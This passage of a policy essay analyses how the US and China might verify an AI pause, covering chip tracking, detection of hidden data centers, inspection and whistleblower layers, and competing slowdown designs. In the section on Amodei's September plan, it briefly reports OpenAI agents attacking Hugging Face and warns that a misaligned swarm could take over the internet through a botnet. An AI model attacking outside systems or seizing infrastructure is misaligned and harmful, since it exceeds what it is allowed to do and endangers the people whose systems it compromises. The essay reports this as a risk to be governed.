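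- Sensors would measure physical quantities such as power use. Inspectors would rerun parts of the declared work on a small trusted cluster, then check that all the declared work adds up to the amount of computing that the sensors imply. A large shortfall would mean that the chips had done something the owner had not reported.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), from Oxford, proposes tapping every wire that carries information into or out of a data center. The taps would record hashes of all the traffic, and an auditor could later demand the original data behind any hash. A developer could still carry out a forbidden run inside, but would struggle to get the finished model out through the wires unnoticed. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tests whether electricity use reveals training even when the developer tries to disguise it. The test can detect training at any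 point in a run, and it caught most of the long disguised runs within a day. That is fast enough for a pause, but the method only works at sites where inspectors can measure the power.

If subtler methods of verification fail, Koopmanschap and Barten point out that once a country's chips are in known buildings, the owners can switch off any whose work nobody can verify, and inspectors can check that they stay off. This would be technically simple, but companies would lose the money they earn by running existing models on those chips. A pause that let them keep running those models, as the 2023 letter did, would need the subtler methods to distinguish permitted use from training.

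### Following the chips

Shavit's system also needs a reliable list of chips, since a country could otherwise hide some and let inspectors sample the rest. New chips should be fairly easy to track. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the world's most advanced processors. Three companies make the fast memory that AI chips require, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could follow every new chip from these few factories to a registered data center, and that a secret factory for frontier AI chips is not feasible today.

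Taiwanese and American records do not cover chips that Huawei designs and Chinese factories make, so China would have to let inspectors into those factories or accept some other way of counting their output. This production is still small compared with Nvidia's, but 29,000 chips are enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP.

Existing chips are a bigger problem. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace most of the others, leaving about a million unaccounted for. But a chip's owner is easier to find than its location. Epoch's catalog of large data centers covers only 15 percent of the world's chips. It focuses on sites big enough to verify from public sources, so a more thorough search would find more.

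China has already acquired many chips that do not appear in official sales records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in computing power equal to 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The gap between those bounds is enough computing power for 45 simultaneous runs of 10^26 FLOP. If China claimed to have declared all its chips at the start of a pause, this estimate would be too imprecise to show whether it had kept back enough for one such run.

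The smuggling figures are an imperfect guide to what would happen under an agreement, because American export controls got no help from Beijing and reselling the restricted chips is legal in China. Smugglers also sold many of the chips in batches of a few hundred or a few thousand, so someone would have to gather them in one place before a large run. Still, enforcement can come late. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware, much of it to China, before anyone stopped them. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists have noticed about a quarter of all diverted chips, though it considers anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible.

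### Finding a hidden data center

If chip records are incomplete, the next step is to look for the data center itself. Large data centers give off a great deal of heat, and satellites can photograph their cooling equipment. In a 2025 test by the researcher Joshua Clymer, software that examined satellite images recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Small data centers use the same kinds of cooling as hotels and supermarkets, so they are much harder to identify from above.

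At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, a 10-megawatt site can power about 7,000 chips and perform about 2.5 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, slightly more than GPT-4 took. In a year, it could perform about 9 × 10^25. So even without concealment, a GPT-4-sized run is near the smallest this method can find, while a 10^26 run in 100 days is about four times that minimum. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that this limit is based only on Clymer's test and that intelligence agencies may do better.

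Electricity records could narrow the search, because a data center uses a lot of power at all hours. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centers above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, which is probably too low because it left out many Chinese sites. But smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines also use power around the clock, and the United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mining sites. Inspectors would also have to request China's records from the same government they suspect of hiding a training run.

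Public mapping projects have trouble even in open countries. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI said that sites below 100 megawatts are less likely to make the news. Even a perfect map would not always show which company was using a building. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as one independent check among several. In China, foreign analysts would have fewer permits and company announcements to compare the images with.

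Detection is harder when a government deliberately hides a data center. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders cannot confidently rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. The 29,000 chips in the example fall within that range, so the public evidence does not rule out that China could conceal a run of 10^26 FLOP.

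Satellites and power records can make a building look suspicious, but someone has to go inside to confirm what it is used for. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand an inspection of any facility in another member country at short notice, and the host has no right to refuse. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests a similar right for AI but notes that no country has ever used the one in the convention. Governments may fear that a mistaken accusation would embarrass them or lead to inspections in return. The right is still useful, because a country that refused an inspection it had promised to allow would give the others good reason to assume it was training in secret.

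### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

Besides chips, a hidden run needs engineers to build and operate the site, researchers to train the model, and officials to fund it. Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide can advance frontier AI. An intelligence agency could keep a list of the leading Chinese ones and notice if several dozen stopped publishing and moved to the same town.

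Scher also recommends paying informants. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A Chinese engineer who reported a secret military project would risk far more than an SEC whistleblower, so Scher suggests offering asylum to the engineer's whole family. Interviews with researchers could turn up inconsistencies, and agencies could pose as buyers or recruiters to catch people willing to break the rules. Polygraphs are a poor screening tool, but Scher thinks even a weak signal might help investigators decide where to look next.

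Suppose a covert project employs 300 people, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of exposing it in a given month. The project has about a 26 percent chance of exposure each month. If the organizers choose loyal people and watch them closely, the individual chance might fall to one in 10,000, and the monthly chance to 3 percent. Baker and colleagues likewise say that the value of these methods depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain.

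AI may reduce the number of people needed for a secret training run. Scher expects AI systems to do a large share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. These systems are harder to find than human researchers and can make a small, loyal team much more productive. They also use compute, so a project that replaced its staff with AI would have fewer people who could expose it but more chips to hide.

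### What is ready and what it would cost

Baker and colleagues combine these methods into six layers: security features in chips, network taps, sensors, whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence. They believe each layer, once fully developed, could verify compliance by itself. Ben Harack and colleagues at Oxford published a similar study in 2025. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, it includes most of the same methods and adds inspections of chip factories and monitoring of electricity use.

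With several layers of detection, a cheat has to evade them all. If three independent layers each have an even chance of missing a violation, all three will miss it only one time in eight. In practice the layers would not be fully independent, because the same precautions could weaken several of them. For example, a remote site with a small, carefully chosen staff would be harder for whistleblowers, interviewers and foreign spies to expose.

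| Method | What it helps to check | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites and national intelligence | Hidden sites | In use now |
| Whistleblower programs and interviews | Both | Could start with little preparation |
| Tracking new chips | Hidden chips | Feasible now, if governments and factories cooperate |
| Inspectors who confirm that chips are off | Declared sites | Feasible now, if governments allow it |
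| Network taps and sensors | Declared sites | Need design, manufacture and testing |
| Logging built into chips | Declared sites | Needs unsolved research and possibly new chips |

Estimates of the time needed for the later rows differ. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published Plan A, a proposal for a verified agreement between the United States and China. The group expects the technology for monitoring data centers to take one to two years to prepare, according to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post by Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the plan and has recommended grants to organizations building the technology. Scott Singer is more cautious, and in Leicht and Singer he calls the science of verification "nascent" and says it is not yet clear what is technically possible. Baker and colleagues give no date, but they expect that a determined state could get around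 the devices until researchers make substantial progress and other teams try hard to break them.

The known costs are modest. In a summary of Plan A, Rodriguez and Cox put the initial hardware at less than $10 billion, plus 0.1 to 1 percent of the price of each new data center, or $10 million to $100 million for a $10 billion data center. Governments may worry more about the loss of secrecy. A device that collects enough data to recognize a training run might also reveal a company's methods or a military project. Baker and colleagues warn that a carelessly designed system could leak sensitive information and concentrate power in the hands of whoever controls it.

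### Easier to hide than missile silos

Anthropic raised the best-known doubt about verification in a June 2026 post by its co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads its research institute. They wrote that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos", as Quartz (2026) reports. They also wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier AI, so the company had no obvious reason to exaggerate this difficulty.

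A the secret training run is harder to verify than a missile silo in at least one respect. A silo has a single purpose, so a satellite photograph of one is close to proof. A data center looks the same from above whether its chips are training a forbidden model or answering users' questions. But a data center that holds 29,000 chips is easier to find than a silo, because it is much larger and uses as much electricity as a town. The claim that training is harder to detect is therefore most convincing for small runs and for forbidden work inside declared data centers. Verification devices are meant to address the forbidden work inside declared data centers.

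Gordon Goldstein, a writer on technology and security, thinks Anthropic understated the obstacles. In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (2026), an article for the Council on Foreign Relations that gives only his own views, he argues that a pause would also require control over the chip supply chain and that China is unlikely to join. He repeats Anthropic's warning that earlier verification systems took decades to build and that there will not be that much time with AI.

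The last point is the most serious because it applies even if every device eventually works. Two governments that agreed to a pause tomorrow would have satellites, spies, informants and visiting inspectors, but few of the tools needed to see inside a running data center. They could start with cruder measures, such as switching off some chips, and use the devices instead once they became available. This would be expensive, and a government might reasonably refuse to pay until it saw evidence that the devices would work.

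Controlling the supply chain is less of an obstacle than Goldstein suggests, because so few companies make the crucial parts. Goldstein's doubts about China are about whether it would sign. Better detection could help a little with that, since a Chinese government that distrusts Washington also needs a way to check American data centers.

### Which violations matter

Verification only has to catch violations large enough to change the balance between the two countries, and early enough for the other side to respond. Shavit suggests that missing a run of less than twice the legal limit may not matter much, because models improve slowly as compute increases.

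A lower limit on training compute is harder to enforce, at least against a government that hides its data centers. If the limit were 10^26 FLOP, a secret run ten times larger would need about 290,000 chips and 400 megawatts for 100 days, well above the range in which Koopmanschap and Barten think a government might succeed in hiding a site. If the limit were 10^24 FLOP, a run ten times larger would need fewer than 3,000 chips and 4 megawatts, and satellites would probably miss it.

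However, by improving its algorithms, a covert project could gain as much as it would from a far larger run. According to research that Scher cites, about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, came from experiments that needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. No known method can find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret laboratory would eventually need more chips to test its ideas at a larger scale.

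### How long a covert project could last

There are few published estimates of how long a hidden run would stay secret, and the answer depends on capabilities that intelligence agencies do not discuss. A simple calculation shows how much preparation time matters. If outsiders have a 10 percent chance of finding a covert project each month, they have about a 30 percent chance of finding it during a 100-day run. But the project also has to collect chips and prepare a building. If that takes a year, the chance of discovery before the run ends rises to 80 percent. At 5 percent a month, the chances are 16 percent for the run alone and 54 percent with the year of preparation.

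Outsiders are therefore more likely to detect a covert project during preparation than during training, unless China finishes preparing before the agreement begins. In that case, the first inspectors would have to find an existing site, and Washington would have less reason to treat a first year without signs of a violation as evidence of compliance. This is one reason to start tracking chips before anyone signs.

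*Introducing Plan A* reports that the AI Futures Project believes the two governments could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. The group calculates that if China used the remaining 1.5 percent to build dangerous military AI, China would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion that gave it a decisive strategic advantage.

A hidden project with 1.5 percent of the world's frontier AI chips would be larger than the percentage suggests. That share is currently about 300,000 chips, enough for ten runs of 10^26 FLOP at once. Based on a comparison in Epoch AI's smuggling report, it is also nearly half the computing power that xAI, a leading American laboratory, had at the end of 2025. Alexander at one point applies the 1.5 percent to China's own chips instead, which would leave only about 30,000 hidden, still enough for one such run.

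The estimate concerns a much more extreme outcome than China breaking the ceiling, so it does not show that China would be unable to do that. It also assumes that a project with a small share of the world's compute would improve slowly. That assumption is reasonable, because the project would have no new American models to copy during a pause and could not sell its own models or hire openly. But the decade is a forecast by the plan's own supporters about a kind of progress that nobody has observed, so it is weak evidence by itself.

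A smaller advantage could arrive sooner. If both countries had reached the same ceiling and China's hidden project then advanced at a tenth of the normal speed, it would be 2.4 months ahead after two years. At a quarter of the normal speed, it would be six months ahead, about the lead American developers hold now. That lead would be annoying but probably survivable if AI progress remained gradual. If AI had begun to improve itself quickly, a few months might matter a great deal.

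Detection will also get harder. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden data centers to fail before other parts of verification, because every improvement in chips or algorithms lets a smaller building do the same work. In about five years, at the current rate of chip improvement, the run that needs 40 megawatts today would fit in a data center too small for satellites to recognize reliably, even if algorithms did not improve. *Introducing Plan A* accepts that no agreement could rest on verification alone once a dangerous model needs only the hardware of a university laboratory. Alexander hopes that this is decades away and wants the two countries to use the time for safety research.

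## What kind of pause would meet the objection?

By 2026, most people calling for a slowdown had accepted that the West should not stop alone. Some proposed an American halt conditional on a Chinese one. Others asked nothing of China and proposed that the US slow down only as much as it could without losing its lead. The proposals differ considerably in what happens if China refuses.

### The terms of the 2026 proposals

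In June, Anthropic said a real pause would need major AI companies in several countries, above all the United States and China, to stop at the same time under rules everyone could verify, according to CNA's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026).

"Pacing the Frontier", a statement that employees of leading laboratories published on July 28, asked for less than a pause. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories, who included senior executives, wanted the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that ever became necessary. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counts 1,224 signatures and says that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. The statement warned that the leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research, and that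 nobody can say exactly how much this would speed up progress. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing consensus that a slowdown may soon be needed but that "no single lab can afford to pull the brake alone".

A government that has the tools to slow down may still be far from deciding to use them. But the AI Futures Project expects monitoring technology to take one to two years to prepare, so a government that started only in an emergency could not offer China a verified pause when it wanted one.

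Amodei went further in September by asking for an actual slowdown. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, he wrote, and the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a misaligned swarm might do. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Under his plan, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Amodei set out three steps:

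1. Each company gives outside evaluators continuing access to its work, much like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible, and take the difficulty of verification seriously.

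Only the last of Amodei's three steps involves China, although he does not insist on taking them in order. The objection still limits the other two. Bauschard reports that Amodei argues democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that he also wanted Washington to keep the chip controls and crack down on smuggling and on China's remote use of data centers abroad.

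In his second essay, in November, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". But on December 6 he wrote that the American industry should pause if the pause was global and included China. He put the chances of China joining at "very low", and added "but we should try", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026).

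These two positions are closer than they look. In November he opposed a pause partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build AI first, and that reason no longer applies if China stops too. His other reasons, that AI brings great benefits and that people can build it safely, also apply to a mutual pause, so he must think the extra year or two of safety research would be worth the delay.

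The table compares the main designs, including two from outside the laboratories: a cap on new data center power and a threat to throttle China's AI development.

| Design | What it asks of China | Cost if China refuses | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional pledge | To stop at the same time, under verification | No lost lead, but no pause either | No stated test; Amodei hopes to gain a year or two |
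| Cap on new data center power | To limit construction and admit inspectors | None, if nobody holds back before signing | No stated end |
| Threat of throttling | To slow down too, in return for relief | Tighter restrictions and more hostility | Depends on the deal |
| Slowing within the lead | Nothing | Part or all of the lead | When the lead runs out |
| Small unilateral steps | Nothing | Probably days or weeks | When the company chooses |

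### A conditional pledge

A conditional pledge fully answers the objection to a unilateral pause, because the West stops only if China does.

The pledge's main weakness is that it does not improve safety if China refuses. A company that expects the condition to fail can easily make the promise, and could endorse a global pause every year without ever training fewer models. Amodei can reply that Anthropic has also taken steps that do not depend on China, and that a public offer gives Beijing something to respond to. The foreign ministry's answer to his December post was much milder than its answer to his September essay.

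Amodei also lacks the authority to make the offer. Only the US government could commit every American developer to stop, and both Trump and Johnson have argued against it. Stan points out that China's commerce ministry treated the September essay, a chief executive's personal post, as if it were White House policy. China cannot accept a pause that no American government has offered.

The language around an offer may matter too. In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a letter to The Straits Times, a freelance policy adviser wrote that it was unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after Amodei had called it "authoritarian" and a "grave danger". The writer cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public more resistant to cooperating with it against a common threat, but concedes that the study didn't cover the leaders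 who would make the decision. Beijing has held talks with people who said worse, and it would probably care more about chip controls than about how it is described. American voters may be more easily swayed, though, and a president would need their support for any deal.

Amodei doubts that a pause agreement would last even if China signed it. According to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026), he prefers a broader set of measures, including national regulations, chip export controls and limits on distillation. He considers a global slowdown without a joint halt more realistic. In his scenario, democracies would adopt security and export measures that also constrain China, while China would limit its own development because AI threatens the Communist Party.

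Such a slowdown would need no treaty or inspectors, but neither side could count on it. American companies would have to guess how far Beijing had restrained its developers, and Beijing could drop the restraint at any time without breaking a promise. Export controls could also weaken that restraint, since a Chinese government that feels constrained by them has more reason to push its laboratories, whatever it fears from AI. So far, Beijing's rules have done little to slow Chinese laboratories.

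### A cap on new data center power

Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a blog post written before Xi's September visit to the United States, proposes that Washington and Beijing limit how many gigawatts of new data centers each may build. The post argues that recursive self-improvement needs a huge amount of additional computing capacity, so even a crude limit would delay it significantly.

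The proposal's verification system is modeled on nuclear safeguards. Governments would declare their data centers of a gigawatt or more, which are visible in satellite images. An agency would keep accounts of processors and memory chips, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear material. It would also send inspectors to declared sites, at short notice if it had suspicions.

The author also thinks that both countries would gain economically. Businesses are years away from absorbing what current models can do, while the cost of racing keeps rising. A slowdown would let AI companies' revenue catch up with their spending. China would have time to build up demand at home and rely less on exports, and the United States could fix its energy policy and permitting. The author accepts that stock markets would probably fall but prefers a managed correction now to a worse one later.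 Investors who expect AI to transform the economy soon are unlikely to agree that the returns to racing are shrinking, and they have a lot of influence over the companies.

The cap is a very loose limit on training. Under the assumptions used above for hidden data centers, a one-gigawatt site could perform about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, more than twice the highest training ceiling that Koopmanschap and Barten found in existing proposals. Developers could therefore train enormous models in the data centers they already have. They could also replace old chips with better ones. If leading AI supercomputers keep becoming 34 percent more energy-efficient each year, the same power will support about 2.4 times as much computing after three years.

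A defender of the cap might answer that it is meant only to slow growth. Companies that could no longer add power would have to rely on better chips and algorithms. The proposed chip accounts could also support a limit on chips, which would be tighter than a limit on gigawatts.

A cap would also have to set each country's share, and the post does not say how. If both countries stopped building, the American advantage in computing power would stay at about ten to one, on Astral Codex Ten's estimate. If the United States had ten units of capacity and China had one, and the agreement let each add two, the ratio would fall to four to one. Washington would prefer the freeze, Beijing would prefer the equal additions, and both could call their version fair. The post suggests letting countries that are far behind build more to serve their own populations, and China could ask for the same treatment.

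### China will not sign up for second place

This disagreement over shares is one form of a problem that affects every mutual pause. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that China will not agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place.

A freeze at each country's present level would keep China behind the United States for as long as the agreement lasted. A common ceiling would give China a reason to sign, but China could then narrow the gap without breaking the agreement, which is what American critics fear.

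Whether China would accept a freeze or a common ceiling depends on what it expects without a deal. If it expects to catch up in two years anyway, a permanent freeze is worse for it than no agreement. If it expects American restrictions to widen its lag from six months to 12, a freeze that holds the lag at six months looks better than no agreement, and a common ceiling looks better still.

Salib and Goldstein want Washington to change those expectations, and argue that it must be prepared to threaten throttling to bring about a mutual deal. Their subtitle, "Trade Throttling for Pacing", describes an exchange in which China slows down and the United States gives up its means of slowing China by force. The obvious means is restricting China's access to compute, including the data centers that Chinese companies rent abroad.

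But a restriction is useful in bargaining only if the government imposing it is willing to lift it. Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", which he wants to use to preserve the American lead. Salib and Goldstein would trade the controls for a deal. If the controls stay whatever China does, China gets nothing for agreeing to slow down. If Washington offers to relax them, it gives up some of the protection Amodei wants. Washington could divide them, for example by keeping the limits on chipmaking equipment while offering access to rented computing, but it cannot use the same restriction both to protect its lead and to bargain.

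Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December study of American technology controls, describes a choice between a transactional approach to China and robust enforcement, and calls a middle path more likely than either. Salib and Goldstein's strategy needs both, because Washington would have to enforce the controls strictly enough to hurt China and then trade some of them away. A middle path could provide neither if the controls leaked too much to worry Beijing and Congress would not let a president relax them.

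The strongest criticism is that the threat could provoke the conflict it is supposed to prevent. Bauschard, citing a 2025 report by FP Analytics, warns that Beijing might act against Taiwan or disrupt the American AI effort if it thought it was losing its chance. Beijing would take a threat to throttle China's AI as a sign that its position was about to get worse. The threat would also support the view, already common in Chinese state media, that safety is an excuse for containment.

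A defender could answer that the United States is already restricting China's access to computing power. The rule on rented computing took effect in November, without any offer to lift it if China slowed down. Attaching an offer to existing restrictions would be less provocative than adding new ones, and it would give Beijing a way out that it does not have now. But China would still have to believe the offer, which is difficult given Washington's changes of policy on chip sales and its withdrawals from other agreements.

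A deal might also be easier if China did not have to stay in second place "permanently," to use Salib and Goldstein's word. China might accept second place for 18 months, even if it would not accept it indefinitely, especially if it knew what would happen next. An agreement could start with a freeze and move to a common ceiling on a fixed date. The United States would keep its lead while it expected to do the most urgent safety research, and China would have a date for reaching parity. Americans who regard any Chinese parity as dangerous would still object, but no agreement China would be likely to sign would satisfy them.

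### Slowing only as far as the lead allows

Amodei's September plan avoids the bargaining problem because American companies can start without China's agreement. They would give up some of their lead to proceed more cautiously.

He described the idea in an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology. If export controls put the United States two years ahead, he said, perhaps it could spend six months of that lead making its own systems safe. If the two countries were level, the United States would have to worry both that Chinese systems were unsafe and that China would use them to dominate. He saw no good options in that case.

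The lead is now much shorter than two years, and a simple calculation shows how much time it can buy. Let s be the speed of American developers during the slowdown and f the speed of Chinese ones, with normal progress equal to 1. The gap shrinks by f − s months every month, so it runs out after gap ÷ (f − s) months. During each of those months, American developers give up 1 − s months of progress. The total delay they can afford before China catches up is therefore:

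delay = gap × (1 − s) ÷ (f − s)

If China continues at full speed, f is 1 and the two brackets cancel. The delay then equals the gap, no matter how sharply the Americans slow down. With a gap of four to eight months, they could gain only that much time, less than the year or two Amodei wants, and they would use up their entire lead to get it. If they used a quarter of the lead, as in his ChinaTalk example, they would gain one or two months.

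The result changes a great deal if China slows down too. If American developers go at half speed and Chinese developers at three-quarters speed, the delay is twice the gap, or eight to 16 months. If both go at half speed, the lead never runs out. This explains why Amodei combines a slowdown with export controls. The combination is diplomatically awkward, but in the formula every reduction in China's speed lets the Americans be more cautious.

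Bauschard objects that the plan depends on a lead nobody has defined, and measurements of it differ by several months. If American companies planned to use up an eight-month lead but were really only four months ahead, they could be four months behind before they noticed. Governments could reduce this risk by relying on private tests and holding part of the lead in reserve, although that would leave less time for safety.

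A more basic weakness is that the plan allows Americans less time for caution as Chinese developers catch up, whether or not American models have become more dangerous. If safety research needs 18 months and the lead allows six, the plan provides no way to get the other 12. Amodei would say that this is why he also wants controls and, eventually, coordination. But if China gets around the controls and declines to coordinate, his rule would require American companies to speed up again.

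In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts Amodei's points that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. He also supports tighter chip controls. But he thinks the plan is too timid. He calls Anthropic's idea of good practice "still woefully inadequate" and argues that by racing to set an example, the company also encourages its rivals to race.

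### Acting alone

Anthropic's own slowdown steps, announced at the end of November, include a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help build that model's successors. The company can keep using its older models during the wait, so it loses much less than 14 days. Suppose a new model makes research 20 percent faster than the last one did. Fourteen days of research at the old speed would have taken a little under 12 at the new speed, so each wait delays research by just over two days. With four new models a year, the total is about nine days. If each new model doubled the speed of research, the total would be 28 days.

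A delay of nine days has little effect on a lead of several months. It also leaves little time to find a subtle problem in a new model, though Anthropic might catch an obvious one before the model influenced its successor. As models get better at research, each day of waiting will mean more lost progress, so Anthropic will have the strongest reason to shorten the delay when the danger is greatest.

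The objection about China hardly applies to a single company's precautions. The American lead depends on whichever American laboratory is ahead. If Anthropic slows down and OpenAI and Google do not, China gains no ground on the American frontier, and Anthropic loses customers mainly to other American companies. China becomes relevant only when all the leading American laboratories slow down together.

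David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised Trump on AI, has responded to AI labs' calls for a slowdown by saying they are free to slow down now. This is a fair reply to any company head who blames Washington for their own company's pace. Nobody forces a lab to start its next training run, and a lab that believed the run might end in catastrophe would have a strong reason to stop, whatever its competitors did.

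Sacks's answer is weaker against what Amodei and the July signatories proposed. One laboratory's restraint does little good if three others continue, and laboratories may not be free to slow down together. Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging", presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to limit output. The government could give such agreements legal protection or impose the same limit on every laboratory. Sacks's answer, like Johnson's similar remark, is also hard to reconcile with the objection itself, which applies to a voluntary slowdown too.

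Another argument for acting alone is that an American slowdown would reduce some harms at home even if China ignored it. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026), a LessWrong explainer for people outside the field, cites an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC in which 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent thought it was too slow. Many people who want a slowdown worry about jobs, inequality or the electricity that data centers use. If a data center strains a town's power supply, for example, the town benefits when the company cancels an expansion. Jobs are a harder case, because American firms could replace workers with Chinese open-weight models.

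josefely nevertheless concludes that a unilateral slowdown does not work, and for loss of control or military domination that is usually right. The exception is a very high risk, which in the earlier payoff example meant that each racer had more than a two-thirds chance of causing a catastrophe. Someone who believes this should favor stopping alone. Few people in the debate put the risk that high, and those who do would still have to show that American developers are about as likely as Chinese ones to cause the catastrophe.

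That threshold assumes that an American pause would have no effect on China, but stopping first might persuade Beijing that the Americans were serious. At risks of 0.4 and 0.6 in the same example, a unilateral pause is better than racing if it has more than about a 21 percent chance of getting China to pause too. At risks of 0.1 and 0.2, that chance would need to be about 58 percent.

Even then, a unilateral pause has to do better than a conditional offer, in which the United States gives up nothing if China refuses. If a conditional offer had a 5 percent chance of success at the higher risks, a unilateral pause would need about a 25 percent chance to be the better choice. There is little reason to expect so large a difference, since Beijing would already have the American halt without giving anything in return.

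A short halt would be a less risky way to find out whether China would reciprocate. If all the leading American laboratories stopped frontier training for one month and publicly invited China to do the same, they would give up about a month of a four-to-eight-month lead. China would have little time to exploit the halt, and if it did not respond, the laboratories could resume training. They would still need the US government's permission to act together, and a month would probably be too short for the two governments to agree on how to verify that both sides had stopped.
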